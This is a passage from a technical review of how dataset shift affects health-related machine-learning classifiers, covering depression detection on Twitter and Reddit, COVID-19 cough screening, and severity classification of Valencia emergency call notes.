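For example, Harrigian and Dredze list twelve neighbours of "isolated" on Reddit for each year. The 2019 list includes "unpleasant", "unsafe" and "absent", and the 2020 list includes "quarantined", "infectious" and "separated". The five words in both lists are "detached", "populated", "confined", "vulnerable" and "insulated", so with k = 12 the stability is 5/12, or 0.42. The lists for "panic" on Twitter have no words in common. Harrigian and Dredze used 500 neighbours in their actual calculation because longer lists vary less between training runs. Using 250 or 1,000 did not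 significantly change the results.

The measure needs a large amount of text from both periods, but no labels. It scores only words that are reasonably common in both periods, so it gives no score to new words. It is also not designed to detect a change of topic, in which a word becomes more common but keeps its neighbours. It can also miss words that change together. In the example, "vulnerable" counts as a stable neighbour of "isolated", although the pandemic changed the use of both. Gonen and colleagues therefore treat words with low scores as candidates for a person to check.

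### Training on stable words only

Harrigian and Dredze used the scores to choose a classifier's vocabulary. They ranked words by their stability between the training years and the test years, kept the top 10%, 20% and so on, and trained a new classifier on each selection. The classifiers were logistic regressions, which add up weighted counts of words and short phrases. The data came from four labelled datasets, two from Twitter and two from Reddit. In three of them, people counted as depressed if they had posted about having a diagnosis. In the fourth, Topic-Restricted Text, people counted as depressed if they had started a discussion in Reddit's depression forum. To make the task less trivial, the researchers removed posts that mentioned mental health or came from support forums.

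The table shows some of the F1 scores on later posts. Every test set had equal numbers of depressed and control users, so differences in prevalence do not distort the comparison.

| Dataset | Training years | Test years | All common words | Words common in both periods | Most stable words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLPsych (Twitter) | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 0.656 | 0.677 | 0.715 |
| Multi-Task Learning (Twitter) | 2012–13 | 2015–16 | 0.699 | 0.775 | 0.783 |
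| Multi-Task Learning (Twitter) | 2012–15 | 2015–16 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| Topic-Restricted Text (Reddit) | 2016–17 | 2019–20 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.666 |
| SMHD (Reddit) | 2013–14 | 2017–18 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.804 |

Little of the largest improvement, from 0.699 to 0.783, came from accounting for semantic shift. Dropping words that had become rare by the test years raised the score to 0.775, and choosing the most stable of the remaining words added 0.008. Training on posts up to 2015, without any word selection, gave a higher score of 0.799. On CLPsych, the stability scores contributed more, 0.038 of the total gain of 0.059.

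The gains were small or absent on Reddit. Harrigian and Dredze attribute this to differences between the platforms, since conversations on Twitter follow the news while Reddit's forums form around lasting interests. Words on Reddit also had higher stability scores. The comparison slightly favours the stable vocabularies because each is scored at its best size, while the two simpler methods had no size to choose. However, the best size tended to match the one that worked best within the training years, so a developer could pick a reasonable size without labels from the later period.

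The classifier's weights came from Facebook posts written around a decade earlier. Mangalik and colleagues had also removed words that were much more or less common on Twitter in 2019–20 than on Facebook, which cut the vocabulary from 7,680 words to fewer than 6,000. But frequency is only an indirect sign of meaning. The filter also compared Facebook with both years of Twitter together, so it could not identify words whose use changed in March 2020.

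### Similar accuracy, different trends

In their main experiment, Harrigian and Dredze trained classifiers on all years of each labelled dataset and applied them to new samples of about 25,000 Twitter users and 41,000 Reddit users. They counted a user as depressed if the predicted probability exceeded 0.5. They compared March to July 2019 with the same months of 2020 to cancel out seasonal effects, then repeated the calculation with vocabularies of different sizes, chosen for stability.

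On held-out users from the older labelled data, F1 scores were nearly the same for every vocabulary that kept at least 40% of the words, but the estimated changes in depression differed. Some vocabularies led to an estimated rise and others to a fall. With the Multi-Task Learning data, the highest and lowest estimates were nearly ten percentage points apart. That range covers all vocabulary sizes, so some of it may come from small vocabularies that were also less accurate on the older data.

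The problem cannot be detected in older test data, because "isolated" has its older meaning there and the classifier's weight for it is right. Once the meaning changes, even a small error in the weights can change how a user is classified. For example, a user with a predicted probability of 0.45 has log-odds of −0.20, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its weights. If a few extra mentions of isolation and panic add 0.30, the probability becomes 0.52 and the user counts as depressed. When millions of people start discussing the same event, many of those just below the threshold cross it together, so a larger sample does not average out the errors.

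For three of the four training datasets, estimates from the stable vocabularies tended to show smaller changes. The experiment can't establish whether these estimates were closer to the truth, because nobody knows which users in the new samples were depressed. Leaving "isolated" out of the vocabulary may keep a classifier from flagging people who were only discussing quarantine, but it may also cause the classifier to miss people whom quarantine made lonely.

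The stability scores in this experiment may also have hidden some of the shift, because the researchers compared each labelled dataset with posts from the whole period from January 2019 to July 2020. Fourteen of those eighteen months came before March 2020, so a word that changed only during the pandemic could still have received a fairly high stability score.

### Diagnoses that go out of date

Retraining a classifier on recent posts requires recent labels. Newer posts by the same people are easy to download, but the original diagnoses may no longer apply, because depression comes in episodes and people recover. Harrigian and Dredze (2022) examined this problem in *Then and Now* by updating the CLPsych dataset, whose depression group had disclosed a diagnosis on Twitter more than five years before. They retrieved the accounts of 444 of the 477 people in the depression group, but only 172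 of the 872 controls.

One of the researchers read up to 30 tweets per person from each period, the ones that had most raised the classifier's estimate. About 76% of the depression group showed some evidence of depression in 2012–15, 45% in 2015–18 and 39% in 2018–21. These figures are rough, because two other readers agreed only moderately with the first and an illness can easily go unseen in 30 tweets. Some labels were wrong from the start, since about 4% of the control group showed strong evidence of depression in the first period.

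If half the labels had gone out of date, accuracy should have fallen a long way. It hardly did, as the AUROC values show.

| Trained on | Tested on 2012–15 | Tested on 2015–18 | Tested on 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–15 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–21 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

On the newest posts, the model trained on the oldest posts did as well as the model trained on the newest. Training on newer posts with old labels therefore gave no advantage.

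The scores may have stayed stable partly because the classifiers were detecting the kind of person who announces a diagnosis in public. People in the depression group tended to write openly about sex, drugs and family conflict, whether or not they currently seemed depressed. Before training, the researchers also filtered out a surplus of pop stars' fan accounts from the depression group and of daily horoscopes from the control group. These are shortcut features, like the silences in the dementia recordings. They are a problem for pandemic estimates because a classifier that detects a lasting habit of disclosure may keep its AUROC for years and still respond only weakly when somebody becomes ill.

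Harrigian and Dredze recommend recording each diagnosis date and any other psychiatric conditions, and choosing controls who resemble the depression group in more than age and sex. Dated diagnoses would let researchers train on posts from around the time of the illness, but people who disclose a diagnosis would still not be representative of those who don't.

### Do contextual language models solve the problem?

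The classifiers in these experiments counted words and short phrases, so they had little ability to distinguish between senses of a word, such as "panic" in "panic buying" and "panic attack". Contextual language models such as Google's BERT (2018) represent each word differently depending on the words around it. In most of the semantic shift that Harrigian and Dredze observed, one existing sense of a word overtook another. Contextual models should handle that well, although Harrigian and Dredze cite early evidence that these models may need further training on newer text.

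*Emotion analysis and detection during COVID-19* (Sosea, Pham and colleagues, 2021) supports their caution. The researchers collected 2,847 tweets from January 2020 to June 2021, had crowd workers label the emotions in them, and trained a version of BERT built for tweets about COVID-19. On tweets from the last six months, the model had an average F1 score of 0.600 when trained on tweets from the first six months, and 0.633 when trained on the same number of tweets from the last six.

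The gap varied greatly by emotion. For anticipation, which depends on whatever people are waiting for, the score was 0.485 with the older training tweets and 0.631 with the newer ones. For disgust, the older tweets worked better. A method that also used unlabelled tweets from the last six months raised the average for the older training set to 0.617 and closed about half the gap. In this method, one model assigns provisional labels to the new tweets, and a second model trains on the old and new tweets together.

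The loss is modest, and changes in word meaning may not explain all of it, because the mix of emotions also changed. Sadness rose by 12 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2020, while fear declined. Labelling the emotion in a tweet is also a different task from estimating whether its writer is depressed. Still, the experiment shows that a model of that generation lost performance over a single year even though it processed words in context.

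Context also helps only if the model uses it. In *DECK*, Novikova and Shkaruta (2022) added sentences such as "I want to kill myself" to texts and tested whether the model's estimate moved away from depression by more than 0.1, which counted as a failure. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, passed this easy test in only 73% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Large language models are a stronger candidate, partly because they can classify posts without training on labelled examples, so they need not reproduce patterns peculiar to people who disclosed a diagnosis in 2013. Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025), in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, found that such models performed well at identifying whether a text indicated depression but poorly at grading its severity. The tests covered several public datasets but were not designed to compare earlier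 posts with later ones, so they do not show how a model would perform after a sudden change in what people write about.

*Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) tracked scores in Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. The monthly averages were mostly stable, which the paper presents as desirable in a monitoring system. Scores rose moderately in several communities in the first half of 2025, and the paper suggests that depressive language may have become more intense. A change in topics or membership could also have produced this rise. Without an independent measure of depression in those communities, the 2025 increase is as hard to interpret as the ones from 2020.

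On other tasks, the date of the text still affects how well recent models perform. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both did worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers and better at answering questions about newer news articles. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, none of them about mental health, a model's score on the most recent year was the best single predictor of its score on the next. Using that score instead of the average over all past years cut the prediction error by about a third.

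Rerunning the 2020 experiment with a current model would help show how much of the earlier disagreement came from crude word counts. It would also overstate how well the model would handle a new crisis, because its training data include years of text about lockdowns and panic buying. A monitoring system has to work before much has been written about a crisis, so a fairer test would use posts from after the model's training data end. Those posts would need labels from the same weeks, such as repeated depression questionnaires completed by the people who wrote them.

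## Detecting COVID-19 from coughs as the epidemic changed

Cough classifiers were easier to check than the depression classifiers of 2020, because volunteers uploaded a recent COVID-19 test result with their recordings. Researchers who tracked depression had no up-to-date diagnoses to check against. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that sound could reveal a COVID-19 infection, according to the large UK study *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. Of these, 44 reported an AUROC or F1 score above 0.90.

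Few of these papers examined whether the accuracy would last. In *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection*, Ganitidis (2025) trained a classifier on coughs from earlier in the epidemic and tested it on later ones. The study also tested a method for detecting dataset shift and two methods for correcting for it. The researchers replayed archived recordings in date order to imitate live use, so no patient received a result from the system.

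### Two cough collections split by date

The recordings came from two crowdsourced datasets. COVID-19 Sounds came from an app that the University of Cambridge launched in April 2020, and its volunteers reported their own test results. The Indian Institute of Science collected Coswara through a website between April 2020 and February 2022. Ganitidis used 1,461 cough samples from English speakers in COVID-19 Sounds and 1,996 from Coswara, with the oldest 70% in each dataset used for development and the newest 30% for the later test.

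The classifier was built on VGGish, a neural network trained on a large collection of general audio. Software trimmed the silence from both ends of each recording, converted the rest into a chart of the energy in 64 frequency bands over time, and cut the chart into overlapping 0.96-second pieces. VGGish turned each piece into an embedding, and a final unit turned the average of these embeddings into a probability of COVID-19. The researchers kept each participant's recordings on one side of the date split.

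| | COVID-19 Sounds | Coswara |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, earlier period | 452 of 1,040 (43%) | 165 of 1,395 (12%) |
| Infected, later period | 270 of 421 (64%) | 482 of 601 (80%) |
| AUROC, earlier period | 0.691 | 0.668 |
| AUROC, later period | 0.607 | 0.597 |

The AUROC fell by 8 points in one dataset and 7 in the other. Both falls are uncertain because the earlier scores come from small test sets. In Coswara, the reported sensitivity of 62.96% corresponds to detecting 17 of 27 infected samples. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC gives a 95% interval for the fall of about −6 to 20 points in Coswara and 0 to 17 points in COVID-19 Sounds. The formula treats every recording as independent, so the true intervals are wider if some people recorded themselves several times. A real fall is likely in COVID-19 Sounds, but the Coswara data are compatible with no change.

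### A better F1 score from the same classifier

In Coswara, the F1 score rose in the later period, although the AUROC, sensitivity and specificity all fell. As Ganitidis points out, F1 rose because a larger share of participants were infected. The table shows what would have happened if sensitivity had stayed at 0.63 and specificity at 0.60.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 165 | 482 |
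| Not infected | 1,230 | 119 |
| Infected and flagged | 104 | 304 |
| Not infected but flagged | 492 | 48 |
| Precision | 17% | 86% |
| F1 score | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Precision is higher in the later period only because there are hardly any uninfected people left to flag by mistake. A rule that flagged every recording from that period would have an F1 score of 0.89. Balanced accuracy would be 0.615 in both columns, which is why Ganitidis used it to judge the alarm and the repairs.

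### Measuring the distance between old and new coughs

An alarm for live use has to work without test results, because a new cough arrives before anybody knows whether the person is infected. Ganitidis therefore compared the sounds alone. The system collected new recordings into batches, took their embeddings from VGGish and calculated how far each batch lay from the recordings of the earlier period. The measure of distance was the maximum mean discrepancy:

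$$D=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here x and x′ are old embeddings, y and y′ are new ones, and the kernel k measures how similar two embeddings are. A bar means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are the average similarity among old recordings and among new recordings, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms nearly cancel and D is close to zero.

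The kernel determines which changes affect D. With the linear kernel, which multiplies the two embeddings together, D is the squared distance between the average old embedding and the average new one. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with the old recordings split evenly between −1 and 1 and the new ones between −2 and 2. Both averages are 0, so the linear kernel gives a D of 0. A polynomial kernel of degree two, such as (xy + 1)², also takes into account how spread out the values are and gives a D of 9.

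The polynomial kernel still misses a change of shape that preserves the average and the spread. This would happen if half the new values were 0 and the rest were split evenly between −1.41 and 1.41. The Gaussian kernel can register that too:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With σ set to 1, the distance in this example is 0.04. A value this small would be hard to distinguish from chance in a batch of a few dozen coughs, and a kernel that can detect every kind of change is not necessarily the best one for small batches.

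### The cumulative-sum alarm

Distances vary from batch to batch even when nothing important has happened. To avoid reacting to every fluctuation, Ganitidis passed them to a cumulative-sum algorithm, which adds up changes over time. The usual version tracks the values themselves, but this one tracks the relative change from one batch to the next. In the algorithm's standard form, that is

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\frac{D_t-D_{t-1}}{D_{t-1}}-\delta\right)$$

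where δ is the rise that the system tolerates in each step. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. For COVID-19 Sounds, δ was 0.2 and h was 0.5. If the distance goes from 0.10 to 0.14, 0.20 and 0.27, it rises by 40%, 43% and 35%. The parts above the tolerance are 20%, 23% and 15%, which add up to 58%, so the third rise triggers the alarm.

Because the alarm uses relative changes, it can miss a steady rise in the distance. If the distance grew by 15% with every batch, it would quadruple in ten batches while S stayed at zero. The alarm therefore suits a sudden new wave better than a slow change in who uses an app. It can also be too sensitive when the distance is close to zero, because a tiny rise is then a large relative change.

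### How accurate was the alarm?

For COVID-19 Sounds, the best settings were seven-day windows overlapping by three days, at least 40 recordings per batch and the polynomial kernel. Ganitidis reports that with these settings the alarm classified 91.3% of batches correctly, with a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 93.2%. For Coswara, the best settings were ten-day windows without overlap, at least 20 recordings per batch, a tolerance of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.7. Accuracy was 89.7%, sensitivity 85.2% and specificity 92.1%.

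The study's preprint, *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (Ganitidis, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2024), reports different scores for the same settings, with lower accuracy on both datasets. On COVID-19 Sounds, accuracy was 80%, sensitivity 66% and specificity 100%. On Coswara, accuracy was 86%, sensitivity 86% and specificity 81%. The main text of the published article does not explain the difference.

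To tune the alarm, the researchers trained a separate network on the first 70% of the earlier period, ran the alarm on the remaining 30%, and chose the settings that best identified the batches where the network did badly. They had more than 5,000 combinations to choose from, even before counting the choice of batch size. The detection scores are too optimistic because they come from the same recordings used to choose the settings. The preprint's scores for COVID-19 Sounds are also consistent with as few as five batches, three of them bad, of which the alarm caught two. The tests of the repairs avoid this tuning problem because the researchers did not use the later period to choose the settings.

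Another weakness is that a batch counted as bad whenever the network's balanced accuracy in it was below its score on its own test set. In a batch of 20 infected and 20 uninfected people, a network with a true balanced accuracy of 63% will score anywhere from about 48% to 78% by chance, so roughly half of all batches would count as bad even if nothing had changed. The problem is worse in Coswara, because at the earlier period's infection rate a batch of 20 would include only two or three infected people. The tuning therefore favoured settings that matched partly random labels.

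### Retraining without new labels

When the alarm went off, the system retrained the network in one of two ways. The first was unsupervised domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new distribution using unlabelled data. The network received a batch of old coughs with test results and a batch of new coughs without them. It learned to classify the old coughs correctly while making the maximum mean discrepancy between the old and new embeddings as small as possible. This is intended to make the network discard whatever differs between the periods, such as background noise, and keep what indicates infection.

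Adapting the network mostly helped on COVID-19 Sounds. In the preprint, the largest gains in balanced accuracy after the five adaptations were 6%, 8%, a little over 4%, 15% and 24%. But after the first and fourth adaptations, the AUROC, sensitivity and F1 score were lower than without any retraining. Results on Coswara were erratic. The first adaptation made the network worse for two batches before it improved. The second made it worse for six batches, and then it only returned to the level of the original network. The later two brought gains of up to 10% and 15%.

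Ganitidis suggests that Coswara was harder because its participants had changed so much between the periods. A more specific reason to expect trouble is that adaptation matches the distributions of the inputs, which is the wrong goal when prior shift has changed the proportion of people who are ill. Suppose that a network classified Coswara's earlier coughs perfectly and so flagged 12% of them. If adaptation gave the new embeddings exactly the same distribution as the old ones, the network would also flag 12% of the new coughs. But 80% of the new coughs came from infected people, so it would miss at least 85% of the infections. In COVID-19 Sounds, where the infected share rose from 43% to 64%, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 32%. Real adaptation is never complete, and the system aligned single batches instead of whole periods, so the damage would be smaller in practice.

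### Retraining with new labels

The second repair was active learning, in which the model selects which new examples people should label, to make the best use of a limited number of labels. After an alarm, the system selected the coughs whose predicted probability was within one standard deviation of the batch's average, added them and their test results to the training data, and retrained the network.

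This rule is not very selective. If the predictions follow a bell curve, it picks about 68% of the batch. It also doesn't necessarily pick the uncertain cases. In a batch with an average prediction of 0.80, the network would already be fairly sure about most of the selected coughs. The datasets already included the test results, so the researchers needed no new tests to get the labels, but in live use each label would require a swab test.

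Active learning improved accuracy more than domain adaptation did. On COVID-19 Sounds, balanced accuracy rose by up to 30% after the third adaptation, and the improvement lasted for 15 batches. Balanced accuracy exceeded 95% after the fourth adaptation. In 36 of 40 batches, the network did better than one retrained on the same number of randomly chosen coughs. On Coswara, the gains reached 40% and 60% after two of the adaptations, but the original network was more accurate in some batches.

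A balanced accuracy above 95% is surprising for a task on which the same network started at 63%. One possible explanation is leakage. Successive windows in COVID-19 Sounds shared three of their seven days, so a cough used to train the network could reappear in the next batch it was tested on. The study describes no step to remove such repeats, or to keep a participant's later recordings out of later batches. Repeated participants can inflate accuracy because a network can learn to link a person's voice to their label. In *Sounds of COVID-19*, which used the same collection, Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) reported a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.78 for people whose recordings appeared in both training and test data, compared with 0.65 and 0.69 when they kept participants apart.

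### Peak gains and typical gains

The gains in the study's abstract are up to 22% and 24% for domain adaptation and up to 30% and 60% for active learning. These are the largest gains in any batch, not averages. They also seem to be relative, so a rise from 50% to 80% would count as a 60% gain.

With small batches, chance alone produces large peak gains. If two classifiers each had a balanced accuracy of 63% and made independent errors, the largest lead of one over the other across 40 separate batches of 20 infected and 20 uninfected people would be about 23 percentage points on average, a relative gain of more than a third. The gap would be smaller for two versions of one network, because they make many of the same errors, but a peak gain of 20% is still weak evidence of a repair.

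Gains that persist are better evidence that the methods work. Ganitidis describes most improvements from domain adaptation on COVID-19 Sounds as between 10% and 20%. Box plots of all the batches show that both methods brought balanced accuracy closer to its original level on both datasets. The article does not report the average gain over the whole later period, which a clinic would need in order to decide whether retraining was worthwhile.

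### A change in the virus or in the volunteers?

The study attributes the fall in accuracy to an evolving epidemic, but a crowdsourced dataset can also change because different people join. The apparent prior shift in Coswara largely reflects where the researchers were recruiting. The infected share of 80% in its later period is unrelated to the share of infected people in India. Bhattacharya, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in their description of the dataset, *Coswara*, report that more than 95% of infected participants joined through hospitals and health centres, while the website's link also spread through social media and word of mouth.

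A change in who is recruited can lower a classifier's accuracy even if the virus, the microphones and the sound of each kind of patient stay the same. Han and colleagues tested their classifier separately on people with and without symptoms. It flagged 67% of infected people with symptoms and 50% of those without. Among uninfected people, it wrongly flagged 44% of those with symptoms and 15% of those without. In their data, 84% of infected and 49% of uninfected participants had symptoms, which implies a balanced accuracy of about 68%. If 90% of the uninfected participants had symptoms instead, perhaps because the app had become popular with people who had colds, the balanced accuracy would be about 62%. This six-point loss is of the same order as the falls in the date-split test.

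Han and colleagues also deliberately distorted their training data. When 85% of the uninfected participants were women, the classifier learned to classify women as uninfected, and its sensitivity for them was 0.23. Some distorted designs raised the AUROC from 0.71, with balanced data, to as high as 0.90.

### Matching infected and uninfected participants

The UK study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2024, gives the best evidence on recruitment. Between March 2021 and March 2022, its researchers worked with the UK Health Security Agency to collect recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive in a laboratory test. Most participants came through NHS Test and Trace, where people usually took a test because they had symptoms. The others came from a survey of randomly chosen residents of England.

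With a random split into training and test data, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.846 from a single spoken sentence. The AUROC fell to 0.619 on a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people matched on age, gender, recruitment route and symptoms such as cough and sore throat. The table compares the voice classifier with a single yes-or-no question about whether the person had any symptoms.

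| Participants in the test | AUROC of the symptom question | AUROC of the voice classifier |
|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Resampled to resemble the general population | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.62 |

In the first two rows, the voice classifier did about as well as the question. Most of its advantage over chance disappeared once symptoms could no longer help, which suggests that it was largely detecting symptoms. A model that used age, gender and the full list of symptoms reached 0.757 in the resampled population, and adding the voice score raised this to 0.787. Whether that small gain was useful depended on the infection rate and on how harmful missed infections and needless isolation were.

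Matching on symptoms is a severe test because COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats, so matching removes an effect of the disease along with the effects of recruitment. An AUROC of 0.62 therefore means that the recording adds little to what people can report about themselves, though a cough may still contain more information about infection than that score suggests. The study also found signs that part of the remaining performance came from unreported symptoms or the recording environment.

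The study also set aside everyone who joined after 29 November 2021, around the time the omicron variant reached Britain. This makes it possible to compare the effects of time and matching. All AUROC values below come from the same type of network, trained on earlier participants.

| Recording | Earlier test | Later test | Earlier test, matched | Later test, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.619 | 0.621 |
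| Single cough | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.561 | 0.559 |

The passage of time made almost no difference to accuracy, but matching lowered it by about 20 points. The slight rise in the unmatched results is not an improvement, because the researchers had made the earlier test harder by filling it with places and groups missing from the training data. The matched columns are the fairer comparison, and they show the same accuracy before and after the new variant arrived. However, the recordings span only a year and, unlike both of Ganitidis's datasets, do not include the first months of the epidemic.

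### Omicron and delta in the Coswara recordings

Coswara's developers also found stable accuracy over time. *Coswara* (Bhattacharya, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes their online screening tool, which returned a probability of COVID-19 within a minute. In the research data, a classifier that combined nine kinds of sound with symptoms had an AUROC of 0.911 on recordings from before December 2021 and 0.923 on later ones. According to the dataset paper, the training data came from before December 2021, but the paper also describes a random split of the recordings, so this may not be a clean test on later data.

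Mask wearing and vaccination became more or less common as the epidemic went on, and the same analysis shows that both could affect accuracy. The AUROC was 0.838 for people who wore a mask while recording and 0.909 for those who did not. At a specificity of 95%, the classifier detected 32% of infections among vaccinated people and 53% among unvaccinated people, possibly because vaccinated people had milder symptoms. The masked and vaccinated groups were both small.

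Changes in the virus may also have altered the sounds. In laboratory work, omicron multiplied faster than delta in the airways and more slowly in the lungs. Bhattacharya, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the impact of SARS-CoV-2 variants on respiratory sound signals*, trained classifiers to tell infected people in the omicron wave from those in earlier waves. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.89 with all nine sounds together and about 0.65 with coughs alone. If infected people sound different with each variant, concept shift will affect a classifier trained on one wave and used in the next.

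The researchers inferred each patient's variant from the recording date, without sequencing the virus. Their classifier could therefore have relied on other things that changed between the waves, including masks, vaccination, phones and recruiting hospitals. Comparing healthy people recorded in the same two periods would have tested this, because a classifier that could tell them apart would be detecting differences between the periods. The study instead compared two random groups of healthy people.

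Changes in who took part could therefore explain most of the apparent drift in the cough datasets, and chance could explain some of the rest, but the published results don't allow an exact division. Ganitidis found that the alarms coincided with significant changes in how infections were distributed over time, age and gender, which fits this explanation. Ganitidis treats the coincidence as evidence that the alarm works. In a sense it does, but if the alarms reflect who took part, retraining on the latest volunteers would adapt the classifier to a change in recruitment. A direct test would match infected and uninfected participants on symptoms, age, gender and recruitment route within each period, then measure the fall in performance again. Coswara's later period has only 119 uninfected samples, so few matched pairs would be left for this test.

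## Sorting emergency call notes in Valencia, 2009 to 2019

In 2013, the emergency medical service of Valencia, a region in eastern Spain, replaced its information system, rewrote much of its triage protocol (the decision tree that dispatchers follow to set a call's priority) and brought in new dispatchers. This was the service's biggest change, and its date is known, whereas researchers had to infer what had changed in the cough datasets and when.

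Ferri, Lomonaco and colleagues (2024), in *Deep continual learning for medical call incidents text classification*, used the service's archive to look for dataset shift and to compare ways of updating a text classifier. They tested the classifiers on archived notes from later years, so no dispatcher acted on their predictions.

### Two million notes of about ten words

The archive holds 1,982,746 incidents from 2009 to 2019, with none from 2013. During each call a dispatcher, often someone without clinical training, typed a short note in Spanish, such as "stabbing chest pain with shortness of breath". The classifier used only this note to predict whether the incident was life-threatening.

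The labels came from what happened after each call, including the doctor's diagnosis, hospital stays and procedures. *Deep ensemble multitask classification of emergency medical call incidents combining multimodal data*, by Ferri, Sáez and colleagues, covers an earlier model and describes how 17 physicians agreed on the rules for turning these records into labels. A label can look odd next to its note. One note describes an 85-year-old woman with fatigue, a cough and a low oxygen saturation of 85%, but her call was labelled not life-threatening. She was on oxygen at home, so the reading may have been normal for her.

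| Year | Incidents | Life-threatening | Median words, life-threatening | Median words, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 182,243 | 39.0% | 10 | 10 |
| 2010 | 178,325 | 40.2% | 11 | 10 |
| 2011 | 180,634 | 41.3% | 11 | 11 |
| 2012 | 180,453 | 42.0% | 11 | 11 |
| 2014 | 165,390 | 37.0% | 9 | 12 |
| 2015 | 189,451 | 36.2% | 9 | 12 |
| 2016 | 197,776 | 35.6% | 8 | 11 |
| 2017 | 237,374 | 33.4% | 9 | 11 |
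| 2018 | 231,766 | 34.2% | 9 | 12 |
| 2019 | 239,334 | 34.4% | 10 | 12 |

For the earlier model, the researchers excluded incidents with incomplete records and those handled by dispatchers who had taken few calls, which cut the 2009–2012 data from 1,244,624 incidents to 722,270. The later study has 721,655 incidents for the same years, so it probably used much the same filter. If the new information system changed which incidents had complete records, the share of life-threatening calls in the data could have changed even if the emergencies themselves did not.

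### The share of life-threatening calls

Ferri and colleagues checked for prior shift with the Kwiatkowski–Phillips–Schmidt–Shin test, whose null hypothesis is that a series varies around a constant level. The test uses a running total of the deviations from the average, which stays small if the level is constant because positive and negative deviations keep cancelling. The yearly shares in the table average 37.3%. The first four years are all above that, so the total climbs to 13 percentage points by 2012 before falling back. The test gave a p-value of 0.018.

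The fall from 42.0% in 2012 to 37.0% in 2014 is about 30 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The notes typical of each outcome changed too, so this was not pure prior shift. Until 2012, notes on life-threatening calls were about as long as the others, but from 2014 they were two or three words shorter.

### Guessing the year from the note

To look for shift in the inputs, the researchers took two years at a time and trained a model to tell which year a note came from. They used DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, and measured its AUROC on notes it had not seen. If the two years' notes had the same distribution, no model could do better than 0.5.

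The AUROC was above 0.5 for every pair of years. It rose gradually within 2009–2012 and within 2014–2019, as one would expect if writing habits drift. For any pair that straddled 2013, it was 1. The model could tell practically every old note from every new one, even though the researchers had converted the text to lower case and removed accents and special characters.

This kind of shift detector needs no medical labels. Unlike the maximum mean discrepancy used on the coughs, it also needs no choice of kernel, because the classifier learns which differences separate the two samples. A high AUROC does not mean that those differences matter. If the new software had put the same two words at the start of every note, the detector's AUROC would have been 1 without any change in medical meaning. Much of the difference in Valencia must have been harmless, since a severity model trained only on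 notes from 2009 still had an average AUROC of 0.811 on later years.

The result rules out importance weighting as a correction for covariate shift. If the two periods have equal samples, a note's weight is the odds, from an ideal year classifier, that it comes from the later period. When the classifier separates the periods perfectly, nearly every old note gets a weight of about zero, which leaves almost nothing to train on.

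### Training on one year, testing on every other

To look for concept shift, Ferri and colleagues trained a separate severity model on each year's notes and tested it on all ten years. Models trained on notes from 2009 to 2012 had F1 scores of about 0.69 to 0.70 on notes from those years. Their scores dropped on notes from 2014 and recovered only slightly on those from 2015 to 2019. Models trained on notes from 2015 to 2019 scored consistently within those years but also did badly on 2014. The researchers conclude that these results confirm concept shift.

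It does not, because other changes would produce the same drop. One is the falling share of life-threatening calls, which lowers the F1 score by itself. The text-only part of the earlier model had a sensitivity of 0.638 and a precision of 0.737, which gives an F1 score of 0.684. Life-threatening calls made up 40.6% of calls in that period, which implies a specificity of about 0.84. With the same sensitivity and specificity at the 2019 share of 34.4%, precision would be 0.68 and the F1 score 0.66, a loss of more than two points with no change in what any note implied.

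Covariate shift is another possible explanation, since a model will misread the new dispatchers' abbreviations if they weren't in its training data. The year classifier makes this hard to rule out. If almost no note from after 2013 could be mistaken for an earlier one, there are hardly any comparable notes in which to look for concept shift.

The 2014 scores suggest a third explanation, that the year's labels were noisy or its notes uninformative. The model trained on 2014 did worse on 2014 notes than on those of any other year. Shift cannot be the reason, because the training and test data came from the same year. Prevalence cannot explain it either, because life-threatening calls were more common in 2014 than in any later year, which should have raised the score. Noisy labels could lower the score even though the model had 132,000 training examples. Random label errors partly cancel out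 in training, so the model can still learn the general pattern, but each wrong label in the test set counts against it.

New staff learning new software would plausibly write worse notes for a while. In the 2009–2012 data, Ferri and colleagues had found unusual distributions among some dispatchers, especially those with fewer than 100 calls. In the later study, they suggest that the quality of the recorded data may have affected the model's results after 2012. Notes on life-threatening calls stayed short after 2014 while the scores partly recovered, so shorter notes are not the whole explanation.

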